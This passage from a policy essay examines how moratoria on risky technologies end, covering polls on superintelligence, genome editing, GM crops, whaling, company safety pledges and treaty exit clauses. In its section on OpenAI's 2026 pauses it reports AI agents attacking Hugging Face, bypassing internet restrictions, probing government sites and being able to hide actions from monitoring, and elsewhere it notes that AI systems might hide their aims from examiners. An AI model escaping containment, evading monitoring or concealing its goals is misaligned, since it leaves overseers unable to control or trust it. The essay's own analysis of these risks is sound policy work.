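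Requiring both scientific consensus and public consent is stricter than requiring only one. Someone who wants to proceed needs to know which is missing, because more safety research won't persuade people who object to a technology for other reasons, and a publicity campaign won't make the technology safer.

### The poll behind the Statement

The institute published the Statement with a poll that it summarised as 64% against superintelligence under present conditions and 5% in favour of the status quo. The pollster's report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), describes an online survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, that supporters expected enormous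 benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks. One question was how such AI should be developed.

| Opinion on how superhuman AI should be developed | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never | 30% |
| Only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% |
| None of these | 4% |

(The figures of 34%, 11% and 4% come from subtracting published totals, so rounding may have shifted them slightly.)

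The 64% combines people who would wait for evidence of safety with people who would never allow superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) compares this group with the 5% who want it as quickly as possible, which leaves out everyone who would let companies develop it in the normal way. A fairer comparison is 64% to 16%, still four to one. Tegmark's claim in the press release that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" counts people who are undecided or support normal development as opponents of a race.

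A separate poll supports the general finding. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) asked 1,509 American adults about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. About 67% were in favour and 16% opposed. The question began with a statement that some experts had proposed the idea, which may have raised support a little.

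Bryson Gillette also found that opposition to superhuman AI rose with knowledge of AI. Among people who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% would delay or forbid superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. However, the quiz gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who know these facts have specific reasons to worry, so the result doesn't show that general knowledge of AI makes people cautious.

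Opinions on such an unfamiliar subject may also be unstable. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but the most popular policy was slow, heavily regulated development, so some of them must have supported both.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing has had a similar two-part standard for more than a decade. Doctors already edit the genes of some patients' blood or immune cells, but patients don't pass those changes on to their children. Heritable editing changes an egg, sperm or embryo later used to start a pregnancy, so the child can pass the change on to later generations.

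*On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), the organisers' statement from an international summit in Washington, says that clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible until researchers have resolved the relevant questions of safety and efficacy and there is "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Consensus is required for each application, so people could approve editing to prevent a fatal disease without approving it to make children taller. The statement also calls for the question to be revisited regularly. It describes the human genome as shared among all nations but leaves regulation to each nation, so it is unclear whose society has to agree.

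Research could continue under these conditions as long as nobody used the edited cells to start a pregnancy, which clearly separates studying the technique from using it. Ball objects to the Statement on Superintelligence mainly because he can't see how existing AI research could proceed under a rule of "until proven safe". This objection is stronger for AI than it would be for embryo editing, since a company that trains a superintelligence in order to study it has already built one.

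In 2017 a committee of the American academies of science and medicine concluded that heritable editing might one day be permissible for serious diseases under strict conditions. KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK* (2017) quotes the committee's co-chair, the bioethicist Alta Charo, as saying that heritable editing was not ready yet but might become safe enough to try.

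In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. There was neither scientific consensus nor public consent for this, but the summit organisers had no power to stop him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

His announcement came as a second summit was starting in Hong Kong. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) called his work irresponsible and repeated that it was too early for clinical trials. It also listed criteria for allowing heritable editing in future, including a compelling medical need, no reasonable alternative, independent oversight and long-term follow-up. It replaced the earlier criterion of broad societal consensus with "attention to societal effects", which a developer could provide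 without anyone's agreement. Five people, including the chair, served on the organising committees of both summits.

Some members of the first committee wanted to restore the original condition. In March 2019, Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and others called in *Nature* for a fixed-length moratorium, after which a country could permit a particular use only with broad consensus in its own society. The proposal specified whose consent was needed but not how to measure it.

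An international commission then described the scientific condition in much more detail in the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020). It concluded that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers can reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. Researchers would have to show this in a large group of human embryos, which should have no more new mutations than unedited embryos and no sign of mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry the edit.

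The commission would limit the first uses to serious diseases that a single gene causes, and to couples with almost no other way to have a healthy child who is genetically theirs. Most couples at risk can already test embryos and choose an unaffected one. But if both parents have a recessive disease such as cystic fibrosis, every embryo will inherit it. If each parent carries one copy of a dominant disease gene, only about a quarter of embryos will be unaffected. Couples in this second group would qualify only after at least one failed attempt to find a healthy embryo by testing.

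The condition on public consent was vaguer. The commission wrote that there must be "widespread societal engagement and approval" before any clinical use, but it formally recommended only extensive dialogue before a country decides whether to allow such use. It regarded how to obtain approval as outside its remit. It also recommended that an international panel of independent experts assess the safety evidence, in wording reproduced by the International Science Council. For uses beyond the first group, a second international body would consider each new category and, according to the Royal Society's *Heritable genome editing not yet ready to be tried safely and effectively* (2020), convene discussions of the social issues.

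By the third summit, in London, the public condition had changed again. The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" and noted that societal debate had not concluded. Its minimum conditions for future use were reasonable standards of safety and efficacy, legal approval and rigorous oversight. Legal approval is much easier to get than societal consensus, because a legislature can give it by a majority of one, but people can also check whether it has been given.

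In May 2025, three gene- and cell-therapy organisations, including ISCT, called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing, citing a lack of evidence on safety, the small number of useful cases and the absence of a global ethical consensus (ISCT, 2025). They had held a conference two months earlier with scientists, bioethicists and religious figures, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). In November they repeated the call in response to companies that wanted to normalise heritable editing, and rejected the claim that "the technology is ready" (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). In August 2026, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) argued against any use for "at least the next 10 years",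 which would put the earliest date for use more than a year later than the moratorium proposed in 2025.

The science has improved meanwhile. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Katie Hunt, 2026) describes two studies that used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA. Base editing damaged embryos' chromosomes less than the older method, which cuts through both strands, but both teams still found mosaicism and unintended edits. The ethicist Laurie Zoloth points out that nobody can run a trial of a pregnancy without an actual pregnancy and a child. The first families will therefore have to accept a risk that scientists cannot fully measure, however good the laboratory evidence becomes.

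Hunt reports that the laws of 70 countries reflect the view that heritable editing is too dangerous. South Africa's research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines but withdrew it in 2025, after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates asked for wider consultation. That consultation began with a national dialogue in Pretoria in October 2026, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

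Over eleven years, the scientific condition became precise enough to test in a laboratory, while the public condition changed from consensus to attention, then to dialogue and legal approval. One likely reason is that scientists organised the process. They know how to specify a test for mosaicism, but they have no special authority over how a society should give its consent. *A Reset for Bioethics* (2025), by the organisers of a rival summit, argues against putting science and technology first and calls for public deliberation on a wider range of questions. The concern is reasonable, because a debate that starts only when a technique is nearly ready will take place when investors and patients are most impatient. However, a debate held years in advance may be about something that never becomes possible.

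A country can settle whether the public consents if it chooses a procedure for doing so. Britain did this for mitochondrial donation, which replaces an egg's faulty mitochondria, including the small amount of DNA they contain, with a donor's. Girls born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to their children. The fertility regulator convened expert panels and consulted the public, and in February 2015 the House of Commons approved the technique in a free vote by 382 to 128. The regulator decides each case separately. In July 2025, doctors reported the first eight births. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology had met the Statement's two conditions. Mitochondrial donation in Britain comes close, if a three-to-one vote of elected representatives counts as strong public buy-in.

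### Switzerland's vote on genetically modified crops

Switzerland measured consent more directly, by referendum. In November 2005, voters approved a five-year moratorium on the commercial growing of genetically modified crops, although the government and parliament had recommended rejecting it. The proposal won 55.7% of the vote and a majority in every canton. Scientists could still run field trials, and companies could still import approved products.

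A referendum settles most of the questions that the Statement leaves open, because the law specifies the electorate, the wording and the threshold for passing, and everyone learns the result on the same day. But it records opinion only on that day, and only among those who vote. About 42% of the electorate turned out, so fewer than a quarter of eligible voters approved the moratorium.

The government used the wait to commission a 12-million-franc national research programme of about thirty projects. Parliament extended the moratorium until 2013, partly so that the researchers could finish. Masked activists destroyed part of a wheat trial in 2008, and researchers later calculated that they had spent 78 cents on security for every euro they spent on research. The programme's final report, in 2012, found no evidence that genetically modified plants posed special dangers to health or the environment.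 It also forecast only modest economic benefits for Swiss farmers from the varieties then available.

Parliament then kept extending the moratorium, which now runs until the end of 2030. Citizens have not voted on it since 2005.

Supporters of the crops can fairly complain that Parliament waited for the evidence and then disregarded it. If legislators had justified the later extensions only on safety grounds, the research would be a strong argument against those extensions. But voters can refuse a safe technology for other reasons. Some Swiss farmers sell their food as free of genetic modification, and others may see no point in a technology that offers them so little. Evidence that the crops are safe does not oblige these people to want them.

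The outcome also depends on what the law allows by default. In 2005, neither side had anything like a consensus, but opponents of the crops needed only a bare majority to impose a moratorium, and they got it. If the law had already banned the crops until two-thirds of voters approved them, supporters would have needed to win over about 50% more voters than they did.

### What to ask the experts

The word "safely" in the Statement requires scientists both to estimate the chance of a catastrophe and to judge whether that chance is acceptable. They can make the estimate, but the judgment depends on how much people value the benefits and who would bear the harm.

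Finke discusses this difficulty for a treaty whose limits on AI would loosen when a council of experts approved. The member countries could ask the council for an overall forecast, such as the chance that unrestricted AI development would cause human extinction within 25 years, and compare that with the chance of extinction if the treaty stayed in force. (As printed, Finke's rule would end the treaty if the treaty was substantially reducing the risk, but he presumably means the opposite.) Comparing the two is better than asking for a single number because keeping the treaty also has risks, such as that a country outside it might build a dangerous system first.

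Suppose the council put the chance at 5% without the treaty and 3% with it. At the world's present population, the difference is about 160 million expected deaths. Most people would probably keep the treaty, but someone with a fatal disease that only advanced AI could cure might not, and the council's expertise would not settle that disagreement.

Finke expects governments to disagree with such a council for similar reasons. One government may worry more about mass unemployment than about AI escaping human control, and all of them may be either more cautious or less cautious than the experts. A government that had to obey the council would give up some of its sovereignty, which would make it less likely to sign the treaty.

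The alternative is to ask narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved certain problems in AI safety. Experts are more likely to agree on the answers, and governments keep more control because they choose the questions. But a set of questions has the same gaps as any other list fixed in advance.

The countries could combine the two. The council would answer the narrow questions and publish its forecast, including the range of its members' estimates. Before they see the forecast, legislatures would decide what level of risk they could accept, since a government that already knows the forecast can choose a limit just above it.

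Finke also suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the main risks and the most promising ways to reduce them. He thinks a survey today would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but he expects opinions to converge as the risks become more apparent. Experts may agree that a system is unsafe sooner than they would agree that it is safe, because one serious accident could convince most of them of the danger, but it would take more than a single success to convince them of safety.

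### Vetoes, interests and missing voters

A high bar for consent gives a minority a veto. In the institute's poll, 30% of Americans thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. If "strong public buy-in" meant support from two-thirds of adults, and none of that 30% changed their minds, 95% of everyone else would have to agree. Communities can each decide for themselves about a technology with local effects, as Swiss cantons or American states do on many matters, but this doesn't work for superintelligence, which could kill people in countries that refused it. Supporters of a high bar can reply that the veto only preserves the present situation, while a majority that went ahead could impose an irreversible loss on everyone. That reply is persuasive when the danger is extinction, but much weaker for a crop that farmers can stop planting.

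Americans also make up only about 4% of the world's population, so even unanimous consent in the United States would leave out most of the people at risk. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath (2026), in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, endorses the Statement's demands and wants Britain to lead efforts towards an international agreement. Diplomats can negotiate on behalf of their countries' citizens, but many governments are not accountable to the people they represent.

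Experts often have a stake in whether a technology is judged ready. AI developers may lose money or status if the law forbids their work, and people who work on AI's dangers may lose theirs if everyone stops worrying. The organisations that want a moratorium on heritable editing represent developers of other gene therapies, who could suffer if a scandal over edited babies turned the public against the whole field. These interests don't make the experts wrong, but they do make agreement between experts with opposing interests better evidence than a larger majority from one side.

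Experts as a group can also differ from the public. The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and 1,000 AI experts, and Wiblin reports that the experts were far more optimistic about what AI would do for people's lives. This supports keeping the two conditions separate, since neither group's opinion is a good guide to the other's. But many members of the public would like experts to decide for them. Bryson Gillette found that international scientific organisations were among respondents' top choices to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, and that companies ranked fourth.

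Campaigns can change what the public wants. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalls colleagues there saying they needed "to sell the public on AGI", or people would be angry and not let them build it. The Future of Life Institute announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. Campaigning is a normal part of democracy, and people persuaded by an argument have still given real consent. But consent means less when one side has much more money, or when the people campaigning for approval control the evidence about safety. Requiring scientists to agree before the vote would help with the second problem, because voters would know the risk before deciding whether to accept it.

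Future people can't vote, even though they may have the most at stake. The organisers of the 2015 summit recognised a duty to consider the generations who would carry edited genes, and warned that the changes would be hard to remove from the population. But refusing to edit can also harm future people, such as a child who inherits a fatal disease without having consented to it. The best substitute for their consent may be to demand stronger evidence of safety for changes that later generations could not undo. A country could then approve an edit to blood cells, which the patient's children would not inherit, on weaker evidence than it would require for the same edit to an embryo.

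## How standards are lifted, eroded or never met

Whoever decides when a restriction ends has more control over it than whoever wrote the condition for ending it. Wisconsin's legislators repealed their mining test although regulators had never found that an applicant met it. People also sometimes keep a restriction after scientists have met all its conditions. Anyone judging a readiness standard therefore needs to know who can declare the condition met, who can change it, and what happens if those people disagree or do nothing.

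### Moratoria that end and moratoria that stay

Opponents of a long pause on AI sometimes divide past moratoria into those that ended after a few years and temporary halts that became indefinite bans. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, for example, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for what was meant to be three months. Parliament then voted to phase out nuclear power, and the last German reactors closed in 2023. If AI followed that pattern, people who supported a six-month pause might get one that lasted for decades.

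Dividing moratoriums into types is a useful warning, but a moratorium can change from one type to another. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, relying only on each government's word. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the next month it exploded the largest bomb ever built. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, under water and in space, so people often cite the 1958 halt as one that became permanent, although it had already ended.

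### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One fear was that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. The letter asked for a delay until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. Researchers could therefore meet the condition by improving containment, without finding out how dangerous the experiments were.

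About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated danger, and that a few should still wait. For some of the riskier work, they wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, turned these ideas into rules for the scientists it funded. It relaxed them over the following years as researchers gained experience.

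The people who decided that the work could resume were largely the people who wanted to do it. They seem to have judged the danger correctly, since nobody has traced an epidemic to a recombinant organism in fifty years, but they had not sought the public's consent. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and asked a panel of residents to review them. The panel recommended allowing the experiments with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977, about seven months after the moratorium began.

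### Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017

The gain-of-function research that worries people makes viruses more harmful or better at spreading so that scientists can study how a pandemic might start. In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It would resume funding once it had assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy.

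The pause initially halted 21 projects, but NIH let ten restart as exceptions. A consultancy wrote a risk assessment of about a thousand pages, and an advisory board made recommendations. In December 2017 the government published a review process for future proposals and lifted the pause the same day.

The government had met its condition, but that condition only required it to finish a process. Nobody had specified how low the risk had to be. Critics soon attacked the resulting policy because the agency that wanted to fund an experiment decided whether to send it for review, the reviewers' names were secret, and the reviewers saw only a handful of proposals. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, critics asked why NIH had not submitted for review a grant that supported coronavirus research in Wuhan. NIH replied that the work did not fall under the policy's definition. Federal auditors found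 in 2023 that the policy applied to research "reasonably anticipated" to create a dangerous virus but gave no standard for what that meant. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause, again until officials had written a new policy.

### Commercial whaling since 1982

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments set catch limits, voted 25 to 7 to reduce all commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The decision needed a three-quarters majority, and two switched votes would have defeated it. The members promised to keep it under review on the best scientific advice and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess whale stocks and consider limits above zero.

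By the early 1990s the International Whaling Commission's scientists had agreed on a method for setting safe catches. It needed only the record of past catches and estimates of how many whales remained, and it allowed no hunting of a stock below 54% of its original size. The scientists had tested it in hundred-year simulations, including some with badly wrong data. The commission declined to adopt the method in 1993, and the chair of its scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest.

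A year later the commission accepted the method but refused to use it until members agreed on an inspection system. The demand was reasonable, because Soviet fleets had killed nearly 180,000 more whales than they reported. But talks on inspection broke down in the 2000s, and some governments would probably have rejected any system, because they thought it wrong to kill whales at all. Norway, which had formally objected to the ban, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland followed in 2006, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same.

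| Moratorium | Condition for ending it | Was it met? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Containment yes, knowledge only partly | Scientists, then their main US funder |
| Gain-of-function research | A risk assessment and a new policy | Yes, but with no required level of safety | The US government |
| Commercial whaling | A scientific review, and later an inspection system | Review yes, inspection no | Three-quarters of the voting governments |

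The two short moratoria ended when people who wanted the research, or paid for it, were satisfied. The whaling ban has lasted because lifting it takes three-quarters of the votes, so its supporters need only slightly more than a quarter to keep it. Before 1982, the same rule protected the whalers by making a ban hard to pass. These three cases suggest that the voting rule can matter as much as the science, but they were hand-picked and can't establish a general pattern. Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops has lasted even though a bare majority in parliament could have let it lapse.

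### Rivals and voluntary pledges

A company can withdraw a promise about its own conduct, and it has most reason to do so when keeping the promise would mean losing the lead. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

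Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk. Karnofsky similarly feared in 2023 that a badly enforced pause would take only the most worried people out of AI development.

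The argument is good if a company's pause really would change only who builds the dangerous system. But the new condition doesn't require anyone to pause in a close race, because nobody has a significant lead. This is a serious weakness, since a close race is when developers are most tempted to neglect safety. If every company adopted the same rule, the pledge would bind only a company that was comfortably ahead, which would have little to lose by pausing anyway.

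The leading companies recognise this problem but have not solved it. Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development at the World Economic Forum in 2026 but doubted that countries could agree on it. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. Siddiqui (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, adds that it may be hard to get competitors to agree.

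Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as publicly diverging while both prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI paused some training in August. That month, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed.

### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected projects one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) for two weeks on models it planned to release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model, Astra. It paused internal activities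 that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI reported that these pauses came at great cost and delayed its research. Experts told Fortune that investigating the hack had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)).

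OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer so that it could use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment" (quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). It announced this condition on 18 August and restarted the run ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company used the delay to set higher standards for the safety and security of the training environment. OpenAI had not said in August how much evidence of alignment would be enough, so outsiders could not tell whether it had gathered enough in those ten days.

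One of the August safeguards soon failed in practice. It required staff to pause an activity when a monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run did not stop automatically and that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

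OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences further. These conditions were clearer than the August ones, but they concerned only containment. OpenAI classed the agent's behaviour as misalignment and said the model's training already penalised such behaviour correctly. Better containment doesn't explain why the model tried to get past the old defences. OpenAI dealt with that problem by abandoning the model, which it said it would not train further.

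OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident, and announced this on 23 October. To test its defences, it had directed teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This suggests that the test was serious and that the August hardening had missed some flaws.

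No outsider had to agree before training restarted. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

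The pauses show that a company in a close race will sometimes stop even when stopping puts it at a disadvantage. They do not amount to a readiness standard because OpenAI wrote the conditions, judged whether it had met them, and told the public about the last restart three weeks after it happened.

### Ending a treaty

Governments could use a treaty to decide when waiting ends, rather than leaving that decision to the companies, but past treaties offer little guidance. Finke surveyed eight arms-control and environmental agreements, counting the two ozone treaties as one, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover how a dissatisfied country can leave.

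Five of the eight let a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea used this clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many members do not recognise its withdrawal. It tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, let a country withdraw without giving a reason. Japan gave the required two years' notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

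MIRI wants a halt to AI development that lasts until the danger has passed, and suggests four conditions for lifting it:

- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project develops AI with due caution.

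World leaders might add other conditions, such as remedies for unemployment and for the concentration of power. Each addition would make it less likely that all the conditions are met. If a treaty required four independent conditions, and each had an 80% chance of being met within twenty years, the chance of meeting them all in that time would be 41%. With eight such conditions, it would be 17%.

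MIRI leaves the details open and would give the decision to an executive council, with the United States and China as its first members. It wants few countries to have a say in changing the rules, so that the council can respond quickly. A small council may be quicker than the whaling commission. But if both founding members had to agree, either could keep every country under the halt for reasons unrelated to safety, for example because it was behind in AI and expected to stay behind.

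### Finke's four tests

Finke offers four tests for any condition that would relax a treaty, ranked in the order accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Accuracy and verifiability came up earlier. Sovereignty is how much control the condition leaves to each country, which matters because governments that feel trapped are more likely to cheat or never to sign. Precedent is whether the condition has worked in earlier treaties.

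| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global project to build AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
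| Better preparedness for the risks | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

(The discussion in the paper rates the precedent for having no condition as low, not medium.)

Under international law, the parties to a treaty can end it if they all consent, even if it sets no condition for relaxing its limits. Finke therefore rates the accuracy of a treaty without such a condition as medium. Unanimous consent would be some evidence that the risk had fallen, but one country could withhold consent and keep the limits in place long after the risk fell.

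Companies in a single global project would no longer have to race one another, so they could spend more time on safety. But the project would need unusual cooperation to set up and could become powerful compared with any one member. If the treaty required a particular country to join before the limits could loosen, that country could set its own terms for joining.

Finke recommends the last option in the table. Under this option, a new organisation would have five years, extendable by two, to write the conditions for loosening a limit on computing power. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. Any country could leave at four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

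Finke does not grade this option's accuracy, the quality he values most, because it depends on conditions that nobody has written. The plan postpones the hardest decision to a time when members may know more. By then they will also have had five years to find out who gains from the limits, and a country that gains will want strict conditions for lifting them. Finke suggests that if unanimity looks too hard, the agreement of a chosen group of members could be enough. This would reduce the risk of deadlock but let that group control when the limits end.

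A limit on computing power also restricts developers less each year, because algorithms improve. MIRI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, developers at the end of Finke's five years could stay within the limit and match a system that would have needed 243 times the limit at the start. MIRI would therefore restrict some AI research as well as large training runs. It would prohibit runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require no approval for runs below 10<sup>22</sup>. If research continued at its usual pace, then after a little over four years a run small enough to need no approval could achieve what now takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

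### A rival outside the agreement

Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign the treaty and that some weaker countries stay out. His withdrawal clause covers the case where one of those outsiders acquires enough chips to catch up. He sets the notice period at four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. Signatories could then give notice when an outsider started building and be free to train larger systems when the outsider finished.

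Members can leave the agreement in time to respond to an outsider only if they detect its project at once. Suppose the outsider needs four months to build a site and another three to train a dangerous system. A member country that discovers the site in the third month and gives notice immediately is still bound until the end of the seventh, when the outsider's system is ready. A shorter notice period would let it respond sooner, but then no member could count on the others' restraint for more than a few weeks.

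The clause also lets an outsider's actions end an agreement that its members are keeping. In a similar case, the United States withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles since 1972. President George W. Bush's main reason was the danger of missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states, none of which had signed the treaty. A government that simply wants to leave can also cite an outsider's actions as its reason, because nobody else has to agree that the events are extraordinary.

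Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building such systems. MIRI tries to ensure that outsiders have no such chance. It estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere. Its proposed coalition would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI for permitted uses, restrict chip exports, and impose sanctions on any country that tried to build superintelligence. If those measures failed, members could use stronger means to disrupt the project.

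MIRI's design works better against a weak outsider, but the members might have to risk a war to enforce it. Neither design is reliable against a strong outsider or a member with a secret project. MIRI concedes that world leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Leaving too late and leaving too early

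One argument against long pauses is that they lead to deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends short pauses in many cases, but warns that badly implemented ones could do more harm than good. Letting a pause last too long is one way to implement it badly. In the main example of the basic timing rule, a 7.5-year wait is best for people alive today. If the pause lasted more than about 28 years, an immediate launch would have been better for them, despite its 50% risk of catastrophe.

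A long pause can also make it more dangerous to resume development. If governments forbid large training runs for five years while algorithms improve at the rate MIRI cites and chips fall to a quarter of their price, developers with the same budget could then train a system with almost a thousand times as much effective computation. Years of progress could arrive in one jump, with little chance to learn from the systems in between. Governments that foresaw this might be afraid to lift the limit. Finke's treaty would raise the limit in steps, which reduces the danger if each step is small and the members study the results before taking the next.

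Those who fear a permanent ban add that a sufficiently capable AI system might hide its aims from every examiner. Developers who had to prove that a system was safe might then fail for decades or even centuries. Meanwhile, people who wanted the ban for other reasons, such as protecting their jobs, would defend it. As chips and algorithms improved, governments would have to monitor more and more computers, eventually perhaps ordinary people's, to prevent secret training. A society that had lived under this surveillance for a generation might not easily give it up.

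MIRI acknowledges that governments could abuse the powers its agreement gives them, but thinks the present course is worse, because a handful of people might end up controlling a superintelligence. It also agrees that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but replies that nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that governments can shorten a long halt if the work goes well. Humanity could probably survive most of the other harms from AI, but could not undo building a superintelligence that takes control.

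The basic timing model can be used to compare the two fears. Suppose a pause, once started, might never end, a permanent ban is as bad as a catastrophe, and safety work cuts the risk by 18% a year. The table shows how high the chance of a permanent ban can be before launching immediately becomes the better choice.

| Risk of catastrophe if people launch now | Limit for a person alive today | Limit for humanity |
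|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | 49% |
| 20% | 3% | 18% |

If the present danger is very high, people should accept a large risk that a pause will never end. If the danger is lower but still fairly high, people who care mainly about those alive today should pause only if they are nearly certain the pause will end. The disagreement about permanent bans is therefore largely about how dangerous the technology is now.

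A permanent ban is also usually less bad than a catastrophe. People go on living under a ban, and later generations can reverse it. Wisconsin repealed its mining test after two decades, and three countries found ways to resume whaling. But those bans were fairly easy to escape because no worldwide inspection system enforced them.
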